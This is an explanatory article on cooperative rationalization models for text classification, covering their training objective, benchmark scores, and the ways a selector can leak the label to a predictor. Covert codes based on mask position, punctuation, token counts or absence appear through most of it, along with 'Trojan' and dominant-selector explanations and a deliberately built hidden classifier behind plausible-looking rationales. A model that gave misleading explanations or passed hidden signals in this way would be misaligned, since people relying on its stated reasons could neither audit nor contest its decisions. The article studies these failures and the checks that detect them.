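# Degeneration and Label Leakage in Cooperative Rationalization Models

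## How a selector and a predictor are trained together

Cooperative rationalization is a method for building text classifiers that show which words they used. The classifier has two neural networks. The selector takes a whole text and keeps a few of its tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the predictor assigns a label from those tokens alone. The kept tokens are called the rationale, and they serve as the explanation. Someone who wants to know why the model rated a review as positive can look at the few words the predictor received.

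Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and later papers call it RNP after that title. They called the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder". They had in mind fields such as medicine, where people need to check the basis of a prediction before acting on it. Many other methods explain an existing classifier, and their explanations can be plausible without matching what the classifier computed. RNP makes the explanation the predictor's only input, but the two networks can still learn to predict accurately from words that explain nothing.

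One of the paper's examples is a beer review of about sixty words, whose author gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell. Suppose the task is to predict the look rating. The selector processes the entire review and computes, for each word, a probability of keeping it. A random draw from those probabilities gives the mask, a list of ones and zeros as long as the review. Multiplying each word's vector by its entry in the mask blanks out every word marked zero. What ought to survive here is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and from that phrase the predictor has to arrive at five stars. In symbols, with X for the text, M for the mask and Z for the rationale:

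Z = M ⊙ X = (m₁x₁, m₂x₂, …, m_l x_l)

Nobody marks the right words in the training data. The selector learns only from the ratings, through the predictor's success or failure.

### The loss and the criterion behind it

For a text x with true rating y and a sampled mask m, Lei and colleagues charge the pair this cost:

cost = ‖predictor(m ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ m_t + λ₂ Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|

The squared error penalizes bad predictions. The λ₁ term counts the kept words, and the λ₂ term counts the switches between keeping and dropping, which favors phrases over scattered words. For example, the masks 0111000 and 0101010 each keep three words of a seven-word text, but the first has two switches and the second has six. In their beer experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the penalty from these two terms is 7λ₁ for the first mask and 15λ₁ for the second. Training adjusts both networks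 at once to lower the expected sum of all three terms over masks drawn from the selector.

Later papers mostly classify reviews as positive or negative, so they replace the squared error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. Many also change the length term. *FR* (Folded Rationalization; Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) penalizes the distance between the share of tokens kept and a preset target, which makes it easier to compare models at equal length.

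Ordinary gradient descent can't train the selector through a mask of zeros and ones, because a small change in a probability either leaves the drawn mask unchanged or switches a word fully in or out. Lei and colleagues used a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that draws a few masks, computes the loss for each, and shifts the selector's probabilities toward the masks with lower loss. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) switched to Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each hard draw with a smooth approximation so that gradients can flow from the predictor back into the selector. Most later work also uses Gumbel-softmax.

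The usual theoretical justification for all this is the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI. As Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write it, the best mask is the one that solves

max I(Y; Z), with Z = M ⊙ X,

among masks that respect the limits on length and continuity. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label Y that the rationale removes: I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H is entropy. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is one bit. A rationale that points to the right label nine times in ten leaves about 0.47 bits of doubt, so it carries about 0.53. The selector cannot change H(Y), so maximizing the mutual information comes down to minimizing H(Y|Z).

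H(Y|Z) depends on the true distribution of labels given rationales, which nobody has. Cross-entropy stands in for it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, split that stand-in into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + KL( P(Y|Z) ‖ P̂(Y|Z) )

The KL divergence measures how far the predictor's probabilities P̂ lie from the true ones, and it vanishes only when the predictor has fitted them exactly. The selector's training signal therefore mixes how informative a rationale is with how well this particular predictor handles it, and a good rationale can score badly because the predictor has had no practice on it. (The squared error on ratings in the 2016 paper fits the MMI account more loosely than the later classifiers do.)

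In the usual set-up, Y is the label in the dataset, and Liu and colleagues state that the aim is to find the evidence in the text that best supports that label. *Invariant Rationalization* calls Y the model output, which suggests that a rationale explains the behavior of some other classifier, but the usual set-up has no other classifier. RNP explains the link between texts and labels. This is more demanding than reporting what one network did, because a rationale can accurately record the predictor's input and still be wrong about why the review earned its rating.

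### What the design guarantees

Words with a zero in the mask never reach the predictor. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property certification of exclusion, and contrast it with attention weights, where a word with a low weight can still affect the result. This is an advantage, but some descriptions claim more than exclusion. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), for example, describes the set-up as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification."

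The predictor receives the selected words along with their number and positions, and any of these can carry information. The selector has processed the full text, so a word it drops can still affect which other words it keeps. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the field accepts a selection as faithful once it is provably the predictor's only input. This standard does not require the predictor to use the words as a human reader would expect. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, also warn that a rationale may be faithful to the predictor without being faithful to the dataset.

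In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues set out three conditions that a rationale should satisfy. They write R for the rationale and Rᶜ for its complement, the words the selector left out.

- **Sufficiency:** P(Y|R) = P(Y|X). The rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** H(Y|Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y|R) + h, for some positive margin h. The complement predicts the label clearly worse than the rationale does.
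- **Compactness:** Σ m_t ≤ s and Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}| ≤ c. The rationale has at most s words and at most c switches.

Without compactness, the whole text would qualify as its own rationale. RNP's loss encourages sufficiency and compactness but has no term for the complement. If the selector kept only "from the look of it" in the amber ale review and the predictor still produced five stars, the loss would not penalize leaving out "very pleasant". Comprehensiveness can be too strict a requirement. If a reviewer repeats the same verdict in five places, any short rationale leaves out plenty of evidence.

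### The beer reviews and the scores

Nearly every paper in this field tests on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, which McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky introduced in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). According to Stanford's *Web data* page, the dataset has 1,586,259 reviews from 1998 to 2011 and is no longer available, at BeerAdvocate's request. Each review has separate ratings for appearance, aroma, palate and taste, plus an overall score. These ratings are correlated. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs, and 79.1% between taste and overall score. To weaken the correlation, they predicted each aspect's rating from the other four ratings and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, about 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. Taste remained too strongly correlated with the overall score, so results usually cover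 only appearance, aroma and palate. Bao and colleagues later divided the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into equal numbers of negative (0.4 or below) and positive (0.6 or above) examples.

Human annotators marked which sentences discuss which aspect in 994 beer reviews, and the selector's rationales are scored against those marks. Accuracy is the share of labels that the predictor gets right. Rationale precision, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov define it in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), is the percentage of selected words that lie inside the annotation. Recall is the percentage of annotated words that the selector found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If annotators marked 18 words of a review and the model kept 15, 12 of them among the 18, then precision is 80%, recall 67% and F1 about 73%. Because the annotations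 cover whole sentences, even "the" counts as correct if it comes from an annotated sentence. A high score therefore shows that the selector chose words from the right sentences, but not that it found the words that matter.

RNP's own scores vary a good deal from paper to paper.

| RNP scores reported in | Labels | Appearance, precision / F1 | Aroma, precision / F1 | Palate, precision / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
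| Lei and colleagues | Ratings | 96.3 / – | 95.1 / – | 80.2 / – |
| Liu and colleagues, *FR* | Two classes | 72.0 / 72.3 | 59.0 / 58.1 | 63.1 / 65.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, *Exploring Practical Gaps* | Two classes | 75.0 / 66.5 | 67.0 / 65.8 | 46.3 / 51.2 |

Part of the drop from the first row probably comes from the labels. When *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reran RNP on appearance, keeping 10% of the words, precision was 90.1% with the original ratings and 86.1% with two classes, because a fractional rating gives the selector more information than a binary label. Length matters too, since the original aroma and palate models kept only 7% of the words and the later ones kept roughly twice that. But the two lower rows are nominally the same baseline, and they differ by 14 points of F1 on palate. That difference is larger than the gain of up to 10.3 points that *FR* reports over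 earlier methods, so comparisons across papers are much less informative than comparisons within one paper.

Accuracy is an even weaker measure of rationale quality. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, the field's other common test, *Exploring Practical Gaps* reports that RNP classified cleanliness with 97.2% accuracy, but its rationales had an F1 of 35.6. The model kept about 15% of each text, while annotators had marked roughly 9%. That difference alone would cap F1 at about 73, and the rest of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong words.

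### Three failures that share a name

Wrong words can come about in different ways, and the literature often uses one term, degeneration, for more than one of them.

In label encoding, the selector infers the label from the full text and passes it to the predictor through its choice of words. For example, it might keep only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one.

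Interlocking occurs when training gets stuck on poor selections because the predictor has learned only from those, so switching to better ones would raise the loss. For example, a predictor trained on the weaker of two sentences makes larger errors on the stronger one, so the selector keeps choosing the weaker one.

A selector can choose spurious features even when it isn't encoding the label in its choices and training isn't stuck in a poor solution. The chosen words do predict the label in the data, but for the wrong reason. For example, a model trained to predict a beer's smell rating can select praise for its taste, because beers that taste good tend to smell good.

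*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which later work cites for the term "degeneration", uses it to mean label encoding. It defines a degenerate rationale as one that "attempts to encode the probability of Y using trivial information", such as punctuation or position. Liu and colleagues cite that paper in *FR* but describe something closer to interlocking, in which the predictor overfits to noise from a selector that has not yet learned much, then steers the selector toward more of the same. They also list the remedy that Yu and colleagues designed for interlocking among the existing remedies for degeneration. The two accounts are compatible because this early overfitting can lead the selector and predictor to settle on a code for the label. However, the pair can also interlock without a code, on a sentence whose content is informative but which is not the best one available.

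Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) draw a different distinction in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. They treat degeneration as a kind of spurious correlation called "mask correlation", which arises when the selector picks its words, and distinguish it from "feature correlation", which is in the data before any model trains on it. This helps to separate codes from taste words, but it doesn't give interlocking its own category.

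The distinctions matter in practice because no single check catches every failure. For example, a classifier trained independently of the selector and then given the selected words should do badly if those words are a pure code. It may do tolerably well on an interlocked selection, and it will do very well on praise for the taste of a beer that also smells good.

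## How a selection can carry the label without its words

RNP replaces dropped words with zeros and leaves the zeros in place, so its predictor receives the pattern of gaps as well as the kept words. That pattern can reflect anything in the text, including the selector's estimate of the label, which the selector can therefore pass to the predictor through the mask.

The choice of which tokens to keep can carry far more than the one bit needed to encode a binary label. A selector that must keep exactly one token out of 100 has 100 possible masks, so its choice can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. With ten tokens out of 100, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ masks, or about 44 bits. If the ten tokens have to be consecutive, only 91 masks remain, but that is still 6.5 bits. Random sampling during training adds noise to the mask, though the noise shrinks as the selector's probabilities approach zero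 or one.

The MMI criterion does not discourage this, because it rewards any information about the label in Z = M ⊙ X, and Z includes the gaps. If the text fully determines the label, a selection whose gaps identify the label reaches the maximum, H(Y), regardless of which words it keeps.

### Codes a pair could use

The following two descriptions of a beer's appearance are shortened from examples in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The negative one is "really cloudy, lots of sediment, washed out yellow color." The positive one is "a huge tan head that gradually collapses, leaving thick lacing." A selector that has already classified both could signal its predictions in several ways.

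| What carries the label | Kept from the negative text | Kept from the positive text |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "really" (first word) | "lacing" (last word) |
| Type of token | a comma | the full stop |
| Number of tokens | "really" | "a huge" |
| Absence | nothing | "huge" |

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses the position code to show that a selection can be sufficient and compact without explaining anything. It also mentions the punctuation code, which is convenient because nearly every review contains both marks. A number code can be hard to spot in longer rationales, where an even count might signal one class and an odd count the other.

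A selector could signal the label by leaving words out. It could select praise from positive reviews and neutral text from negative ones, and the predictor would learn to treat the lack of praise as the sign of a negative review. This code is harder to spot because half of the rationales, those for positive reviews, would look reasonable.

Deleting the dropped words and closing the gaps would break the position code, because the predictor would no longer receive the location of "really", but the other three codes would still work.

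What these codes have in common is that the act of selecting adds information. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a formal test. Let v be a set of positions, x_v = a the words found there, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector picks exactly v. A selection method encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on E_v once the words are fixed. For at least some selections, then,

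P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

The right-hand side reflects only what the words themselves support, while the left-hand side also includes the fact that the selector chose them. Many good and bad reviews start with "really", so that word in first position is weak evidence about the beer. Under the position code, however, the fact that the selector kept only "really" reveals the label. Puli and colleagues give a medical example, in which a method selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair color when a cold is likely. A method that always selects the same positions cannot encode the label, even if its selections are useless.

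### Why the best joint solution can be a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that codes can be the preferred solution of joint training. They study methods that train a selector and a predictor together to maximize

E[ log q(y | masked x) − λR(s) ],

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label, s is the mask and R is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept. A feature can be a pixel, a laboratory value or a token. RNP with cross-entropy and a length penalty has the same form, apart from its extra term for continuity.

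Their Lemma 1 concerns an input with D features and a label with K classes. If the input fully determines the label and K is no larger than D, the selector keeps at most one feature per example at the optimum.

In the proof, a flexible enough selector can work out the class from the full input. It then needs K different masks, one per class, to signal the class to the predictor. There are D masks that keep a single feature, so when D is at least K, the selector can keep just one feature per example, with feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on. The predictor learns which mask goes with which class and reaches the best possible likelihood without using the feature's value. A selector-predictor pair that keeps more features can't predict any better, and it incurs a larger penalty.

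Under a length penalty, a genuine rationale of several words scores worse than a one-word code even when both predict perfectly. A genuine rationale of one word can also score worse, because with two equally common classes, a selector that keeps nothing for one class and one token for the other averages half a token per text.

The penalties from the 2016 beer experiments, λ₁ per kept word and 2λ₁ per switch, show the size of the incentive. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" has six words and, in the middle of a review, two switches, so its penalty is 10λ₁. Selecting only the first or last word of the review involves one switch, for a penalty of 3λ₁. If a two-class predictor does equally well with the phrase or the single word, the position code has the lower loss by 7λ₁. Raising λ₁ to get shorter rationales widens this gap, and the continuity term makes the penalty for a single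 word lowest at the two ends of the text.

Later models that aim for a target length no longer reward shrinking the selection to one token, but the selection's position can still encode the label. A block of 15 tokens can start at 86 places in a 100-token text, so its position can carry up to 6.4 bits. Jethani and colleagues make a similar point about L2X, a joint method that selects a fixed number of features. L2X has no penalty that grows with the number of features selected, but it can still encode predictions if the user sets that number to the smallest one that gives the best likelihood.

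Real labels are rarely certain, and a review can be 70% likely to carry a positive one. Lemma 3 extends the argument to such cases by letting each mask stand for a whole set of class probabilities. Suppose the pair needs to express |Δ| different sets of probabilities. Let J be the smallest number for which

C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,J) ≥ |Δ|,

where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i features from D. Then some selector and predictor can express all of them while keeping J features or fewer on average. With 100 tokens and at most one kept, there are 101 masks, exactly enough to give the probability of a positive label in whole percentage points from 0 to 100. Allowing a second token raises the number to 5,051.

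*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that codes are less likely when the target is a numerical rating, because ratings give the selector more feedback during training. The mask has more than enough capacity to encode a rating, so if this is right, the difference comes from how the selector learns.

All these results describe the best solution of the objective, and gradient descent may well stop somewhere else. But ordinary training can produce codes like this. Jethani and colleagues show that L2X classifies handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from one selected pixel.

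### Features that decide which other features matter

A selection can also leak information even when the features in it are relevant. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with eleven features, x₁ to x₁₁, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label depends on x₁ to x₈ if x₁₁ is zero or above, and on x₄ to x₁₀ if x₁₁ is negative. They call x₁₁ a control flow feature because its only role is to determine which other features affect the label.

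The label always depends on x₁₁, so a faithful selection would always include it. Suppose the selector instead leaves it out, keeping x₁ to x₈ in one case and x₄ to x₁₀ in the other. The presence or absence of x₁ then identifies the case, and the predictor can learn a separate formula for each. It predicts exactly as well as before with one fewer feature. More generally, Lemma 2 states that if the label comes from a decision tree whose leaves use distinct sets of features, the preferred optimum under a growing penalty leaves out the features that appear only at the branches. In this example, that feature is x₁₁, so it never appears in an explanation.

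Puli and colleagues use a smaller example where the leaked information can be calculated. A label depends on three fair coin flips, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9, and when c is 0, it copies b with probability 0.9. A selector keeps only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. Someone who sees only the value of a can guess the label correctly 70% of the time, because half the time the label has nothing to do with a. Someone who also knows that the selector chose a is right 90% of the time. The extra 20 percentage points come from c, which the selector's choice reveals even though c is not in the explanation.

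Such features probably exist in real data. Jethani and colleagues note that in patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin (a marker of heart injury) makes cardiac imaging the useful predictor of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the chosen image omits the troponin level that determined the choice. For text, Puli and colleagues wrote reviews that describe the writer's day with one adjective and a movie with another, then end with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending determines which adjective applies to the movie, but a rationale that keeps only that adjective omits the ending.

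Lemma 2 requires each branch to use a different set of features. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) dropped that condition in *Hide&Seek* by using a feature's absence as the signal. In one of their examples, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. The temperature matters only for deciding which case applies, so the selector can keep it on cold days and blank it out on warm ones, and the predictor can treat a blank as "warm". Predictions are no less accurate, and the penalty counts one fewer feature on every warm day.

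Their Theorem A.1 proves this for any feature that affects the label only through the range its value falls in. A corollary shows that some pair with a lower loss than the honest one omits the feature at least as often as the feature's most common range occurs. If only the feature's sign matters and it is positive half the time, that pair omits it at least 50% of the time. Ellinson and colleagues stress that this proves only that such a pair exists. Training may not find the code, and other codes may omit the feature more often.

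They then checked three synthetic datasets in which the sign of x₁₁ decides which formula produces the label, so x₁₁ should be marked as important in every case. INVASE, a joint method that penalizes the number of features, marked it in about 51% of cases, and L2X did so in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all relevant features on these datasets. Adding x₁₁ wherever it was missing would have raised that to at least 99.8%, so nearly all of its misses were x₁₁, the one feature that a code could replace. In a separate test with slightly correlated features and a single run per dataset, INVASE marked x₁₁ only about 6% of the time, which is closer to the complete omission that Lemma 2 allows.

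### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for an explanation that carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. People who see highlighted words assume that the meaning of those words led to the prediction, but a Trojan explanation leads to the prediction in some other way.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe three common forms of Trojan. In a highlight signal, the mask alone encodes the label, as in the position code. In an arbitrary token mapping, the label depends on a property of the kept tokens that a reader would consider meaningless, such as the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes. In the default class form, the lack of evidence for every other class identifies the remaining one. The list can't be complete, because the definition depends on what a reader expects, and a selection can violate expectations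 in unlimited ways. For the same reason, they doubt that anyone could write a training objective that rules out Trojans one by one.

They treat the dominant selector as a separate failure, in which the selector makes a decision from one part of the text and passes on a different part that will lead the predictor to the same decision. In their example, a model wrongly classifies an invented film review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In this scenario, the word "Iran" is strongly correlated with negative reviews, more so than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the prediction. But the selector learned to imitate rationales written by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason to dislike a film, so it bases its decision on "Iran" and selects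 "disappointed" for the predictor.

The selector can turn a weak clue into a strong one by choosing when to show it. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 100 reviews, 60 of them negative, so the word alone correctly indicates a negative label 60% of the time. If the selector keeps it in only 55 of those reviews, where other words already point to a negative label, and 50 of the 55 are negative, then the word is right 91% of the time when the predictor sees it. A reader who sees the highlighted word would conclude that the model had misinterpreted a mild complaint, when in fact it had responded to the name of a country.

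Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the two failures by whether the highlight has value as an explanation. A Trojan explanation contains the basis for the predictor's output, but the reader misinterprets it. A dominant selector's highlight has no value as an explanation, because the selector had already made the decision. Under the definition from Puli and colleagues, both count as encoding, since in both the choice of words predicts the label better than the words do. One of their examples, similar to the film review, involves reviews of the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A selector can recognize from "not great" that the verdict on the film is negative, then keep "terrible", which describes the writer's day, because that word is the stronger sign of a bad review.

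This problem matters in practice when someone wants to challenge a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that both rate a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. If a user argues that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, the longer highlight gives some basis for checking, but "nice" gives none, because words outside the highlight may have determined the decision before the selector picked it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this process "predict-select-predict", although it looks like selecting and then predicting.

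### A hidden classifier behind plausible words

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build such a chain on purpose for a task with positive and negative texts.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, c′, on the full text. It offers no explanation of its decisions.
2. Define a selector, s′, that keeps the first word of the text if c′ predicts positive and the first two words if c′ predicts negative.
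3. Train a second classifier, c, to reproduce the prediction of c′ from the kept words alone.

The finished model has the same bottleneck as RNP, since c receives only the rationale. It should also match the best available accuracy, because c′ classifies the full text and c only has to distinguish one selected word from two. The rationale depends on c′, so it is exactly as opaque as c′.

Anyone who looked at a few of these rationales would notice a problem, so Zheng and colleagues describe a disguised version. The selector keeps the three most positive words in the text if c′ predicts positive, and the three most negative if it predicts negative. It ranks the words by how close their vectors are to those of a prepared list of positive or negative words. A review that praises a beer's color and complains about its smell contains both kinds of words, so either selection would look like a sensible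 explanation. The selector chooses between them based on c′'s prediction, and no one can see the reasons for that prediction.

In the last step, a single neural network can learn to imitate c′ and s′ combined through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. This leaves one selector and one predictor, with the same architecture as a pair that doesn't leak the label. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn the same behavior without anyone building it, and that forcing the selector to include all the relevant evidence wouldn't necessarily help. The selector could include the full evidence, which would make the rationale look better, and add the one-word or two-word cue. The predictor could then use only the cue.

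The construction proves that such a model can exist. It isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one, although Jacovi and Goldberg did find that the masks of trained models predict those models' decisions better than chance. The construction also refutes the common argument that a rationale must be an explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. Zheng and colleagues compare the rationale to the last internal layer of an image classifier, which also stands between the input and the output, but which few people would call an explanation.

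Jacovi and Goldberg propose making prediction from the full text an explicit first step, then selecting words as evidence for that prediction and checking that the words support it. Zheng and colleagues instead want the selection to come before the prediction, and argue that people need to understand how the selector works before they can trust what it selects. Their requirement is harder to meet, because the selector is itself a neural network that processes the whole text. But it would also catch a selector that chooses misleading evidence for a decision already made, which would pass Jacovi and Goldberg's check.

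### Selectors that receive the predicted label

Before an ordinary selector can use a code, it must learn to classify the text and settle on a signal that the predictor learns to decode, all from feedback that comes through the predictor. Some designs supply the classification in advance. The introspective selector in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* receives the prediction of a separate full-text classifier as an extra input, so that it can look for words that support a definite answer. The same paper warns that this makes degeneration worse when the selector and predictor simply cooperate, because the selector already has an accurate prediction and only has to encode it.

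Treviso and Martins (2020) measured something similar in *The Explanation Game*, which treats explanation as communication. An explainer sends a few words from the text to a "layperson", a simple model that has to reproduce a classifier's prediction from those words. They worried that training the two models together could lead to "trivial protocols", in which the models use a handful of words as a code for the prediction. They varied how often the explainer received the classifier's prediction by the end of training, and recorded the entropy of the words it sent, which falls when it relies on fewer distinct words. On IMDB movie reviews, the layperson matched the classifier 93.0% of the time when the explainer never received the prediction, and the entropy was 6.16. When the explainer always received it, agreement rose to 99.9% and entropy fell to 3.72.

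The drop in entropy doesn't prove that the explainer uses a code, because movie reviews share many words like "good" and "bad", and an explainer without a code might also settle on those. Treviso and Martins banned function words such as "the" from the messages and, for their main experiments, gave the explainer the prediction only 20% of the time. With those precautions, human readers of the IMDB messages matched the classifier in 96.8% of cases. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the trained layperson matched the classifier in 93.5% of cases and human readers in only 58%. For the other methods compared, human readers trailed the layperson by at most 20 points. One would expect a private code to produce messages that a trained model can decode and a person can't, but the result calls for some caution because the sample had only 200 texts and the task is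 difficult.

A selector given the true label can produce a rationale that contains more information about that label than the full text does. A selector given a predicted label can't, because the prediction is itself computed from the text. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found that when explanation methods were given the true label, their selections predicted it better than the complete set of features did, by a margin too large to be explained by errors in the evaluating model. Puli and colleagues use "label leakage" only for selections made using the observed label, and "encoding" for those made from the input alone.

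## Evidence that trained models leak the label

The proofs about joint training show that a code can be the best solution to the objective, but training may not find it. L2X did find one when it classified digits from a single pixel. A text model that keeps a tenth or a fifth of each review has less need for a code, because those words can contain real evidence for the label. Several groups have tested whether such models develop codes anyway.

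### Reading the decision from the mask

If the mask encodes the label, a classifier that receives only the mask's ones and zeros should be able to recover the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this on three kinds of trained model, with a recurrent neural network as the classifier. RNP and the 2019 model of Bastings, Aziz and Titov train the selector and predictor jointly. FRESH (Jain and colleagues, 2020) trains the selector before the predictor, so training never rewards the selector for a signal that the predictor can decode. The table gives the percentage of decisions that the classifier recovered correctly. A dash means that the classifier's training did not converge.

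| Source of the mask | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Evidence Inference | 20 Newsgroups | Elec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform guess) | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| RNP | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 33.5 | – | 60.8 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – | 9.5 | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 38.9 | 11.1 | 58.4 |

The recurrent network's highest accuracy on a two-class task was 69.1%, using RNP's masks on the IMDB movie reviews. If the two decisions are equally common, this accuracy means the mask carries at least 0.11 of the one bit needed to specify the decision. If the masks fully encoded the decisions, a good enough classifier would get nearly all of them right. So either RNP's masks encoded the decisions only partially, they did so in only some texts, or the recurrent network failed to decode them.

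The models may also not have been encoding the label in their masks. Labels predicted from FRESH's masks alone were more accurate than a uniform guess on every dataset, and on Evidence Inference and 20 Newsgroups they were more accurate than labels predicted from the jointly trained models' masks. A mask can help predict the label even when the selector only picks relevant words. For example, if unhappy reviewers complain at length and happy ones end with a line of praise, a selector that finds the right words will keep more words in negative reviews and later words in positive ones. A uniform guess is also a weak baseline when a model predicts one class more often than the others.

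RNP's lead over FRESH is therefore better evidence that it leaks the label through a code than its lead over chance. RNP leads FRESH by 14.9 points on IMDB, 7.5 on SST-2, about 6 on AG News and 2.4 on Elec, but trails it by 5.4 on Evidence Inference. Even this comparison is rough, because the models differ in more than the order of training.

The second probe tests whether the kinds of token in a rationale encode the label. Jacovi and Goldberg reduced each rationale to ten numbers: its length, its number of capital letters, and its counts of commas, periods, dashes, brackets and a few other symbols. A small neural network then predicted the model's decision from those numbers. For the baseline, the network received the same counts for the full text.

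| Source of the counts | AG News | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | Elec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 41.4 | 51.2 | 8.9 | 56.4 |
| RNP | 46.8 | 57.8 | – | 60.4 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 47.7 | – | 9.7 | – |
| FRESH | 43.3 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 57.7 |

The baseline matters most on AG News, where the punctuation and length of the full text already predict the decision far more often than the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. RNP's selections add 4 to 7 points to the baseline on the three datasets with a result. FRESH's selections add 1 to 4 points, so part of the increase again occurs without joint training.

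Neither probe tests whether the predictor uses the information the probe detects. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this, and conclude only that nothing guarantees the predictor doesn't use it. A direct test would remove the signal from the predictor's input. Ellinson and colleagues came close to this by filling the dropped features with values drawn from the data instead of a fixed value, so that the input no longer revealed which features the selector had dropped. They found no leakage after that change, even with highly correlated features.

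### Codes visible in the selections

Some codes are easy to spot by inspection. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, trained models that pick one whole sentence from a beer or hotel review and classify the review from it. They report in an appendix that these models degenerated "in most cases", usually through a position code in which the selector came, as training went on, to pick the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other.

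The predictor pools the sentence vectors, which should hide where the chosen sentence stood in the review. It probably recognized opening sentences by their content, since reviewers tend to open in similar ways. If so, a code based on sentence position can work even when the predictor doesn't receive positions.

Plyler and Chi screen out these models with a check on the development set, the held-out data they use to choose between saved versions of a model. They divide the position of each selected sentence by the number of sentences in its review, sort the results into ten bins, and compare the two classes in each bin. If the classes differ by more than 20% in any bin, they discard that version. For example, they would reject a model that selects a sentence from the first tenth of the review in half of the positive reviews but only 10% of the negative ones. They also apply the check to the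 first and second sentences separately, because the codes tended to involve the first.

The check needs no human annotations, but it detects only position codes. A model could pass and still leak the label by choosing factual sentences for one class and opinions for the other. If reviewers put complaints early and praise late, a selector that doesn't leak the label could fail. Plyler and Chi don't report how many runs degenerated, so "most cases" is the only estimate of frequency.

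The check also affects how to interpret their scores, because they chose their standard jointly trained baseline from the versions that passed it. That baseline reached an average precision of 47.5% on appearance, 56.0% on smell and 23.1% on palate. The ratings in these reviews are correlated, so a selector can pick the wrong text even when it isn't encoding the label in its selection.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues also show an example of a trained model leaking the label through punctuation. RNP selected only a full stop from a review with a positive appearance rating and still predicted the label correctly. They describe the example as cherry-picked and don't say how often this happened.

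Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to count such cases in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. They built RNP on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, and tested it on beer aroma. They counted a review as a failure if the prediction was correct but the rationale covered at most 20% of the annotated words and at least 50% of its tokens were punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. By this definition, 12.4% of the test reviews were failures. With both thresholds set to 30%, the figure was 69.8%. They also report that failures were much more common with BERT than with a small recurrent network.

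The higher figure is weak evidence of codes. Yuan and colleagues class half of the twelve tokens in "the smell is of roasted malt and a hint of coffee." as meaningless, yet the sentence is good evidence about aroma. If it were the whole rationale and the annotators had marked 45 tokens, the review would count as a failure under the looser limits. The 12.4% is more informative, but it could still include short, sensible phrases.

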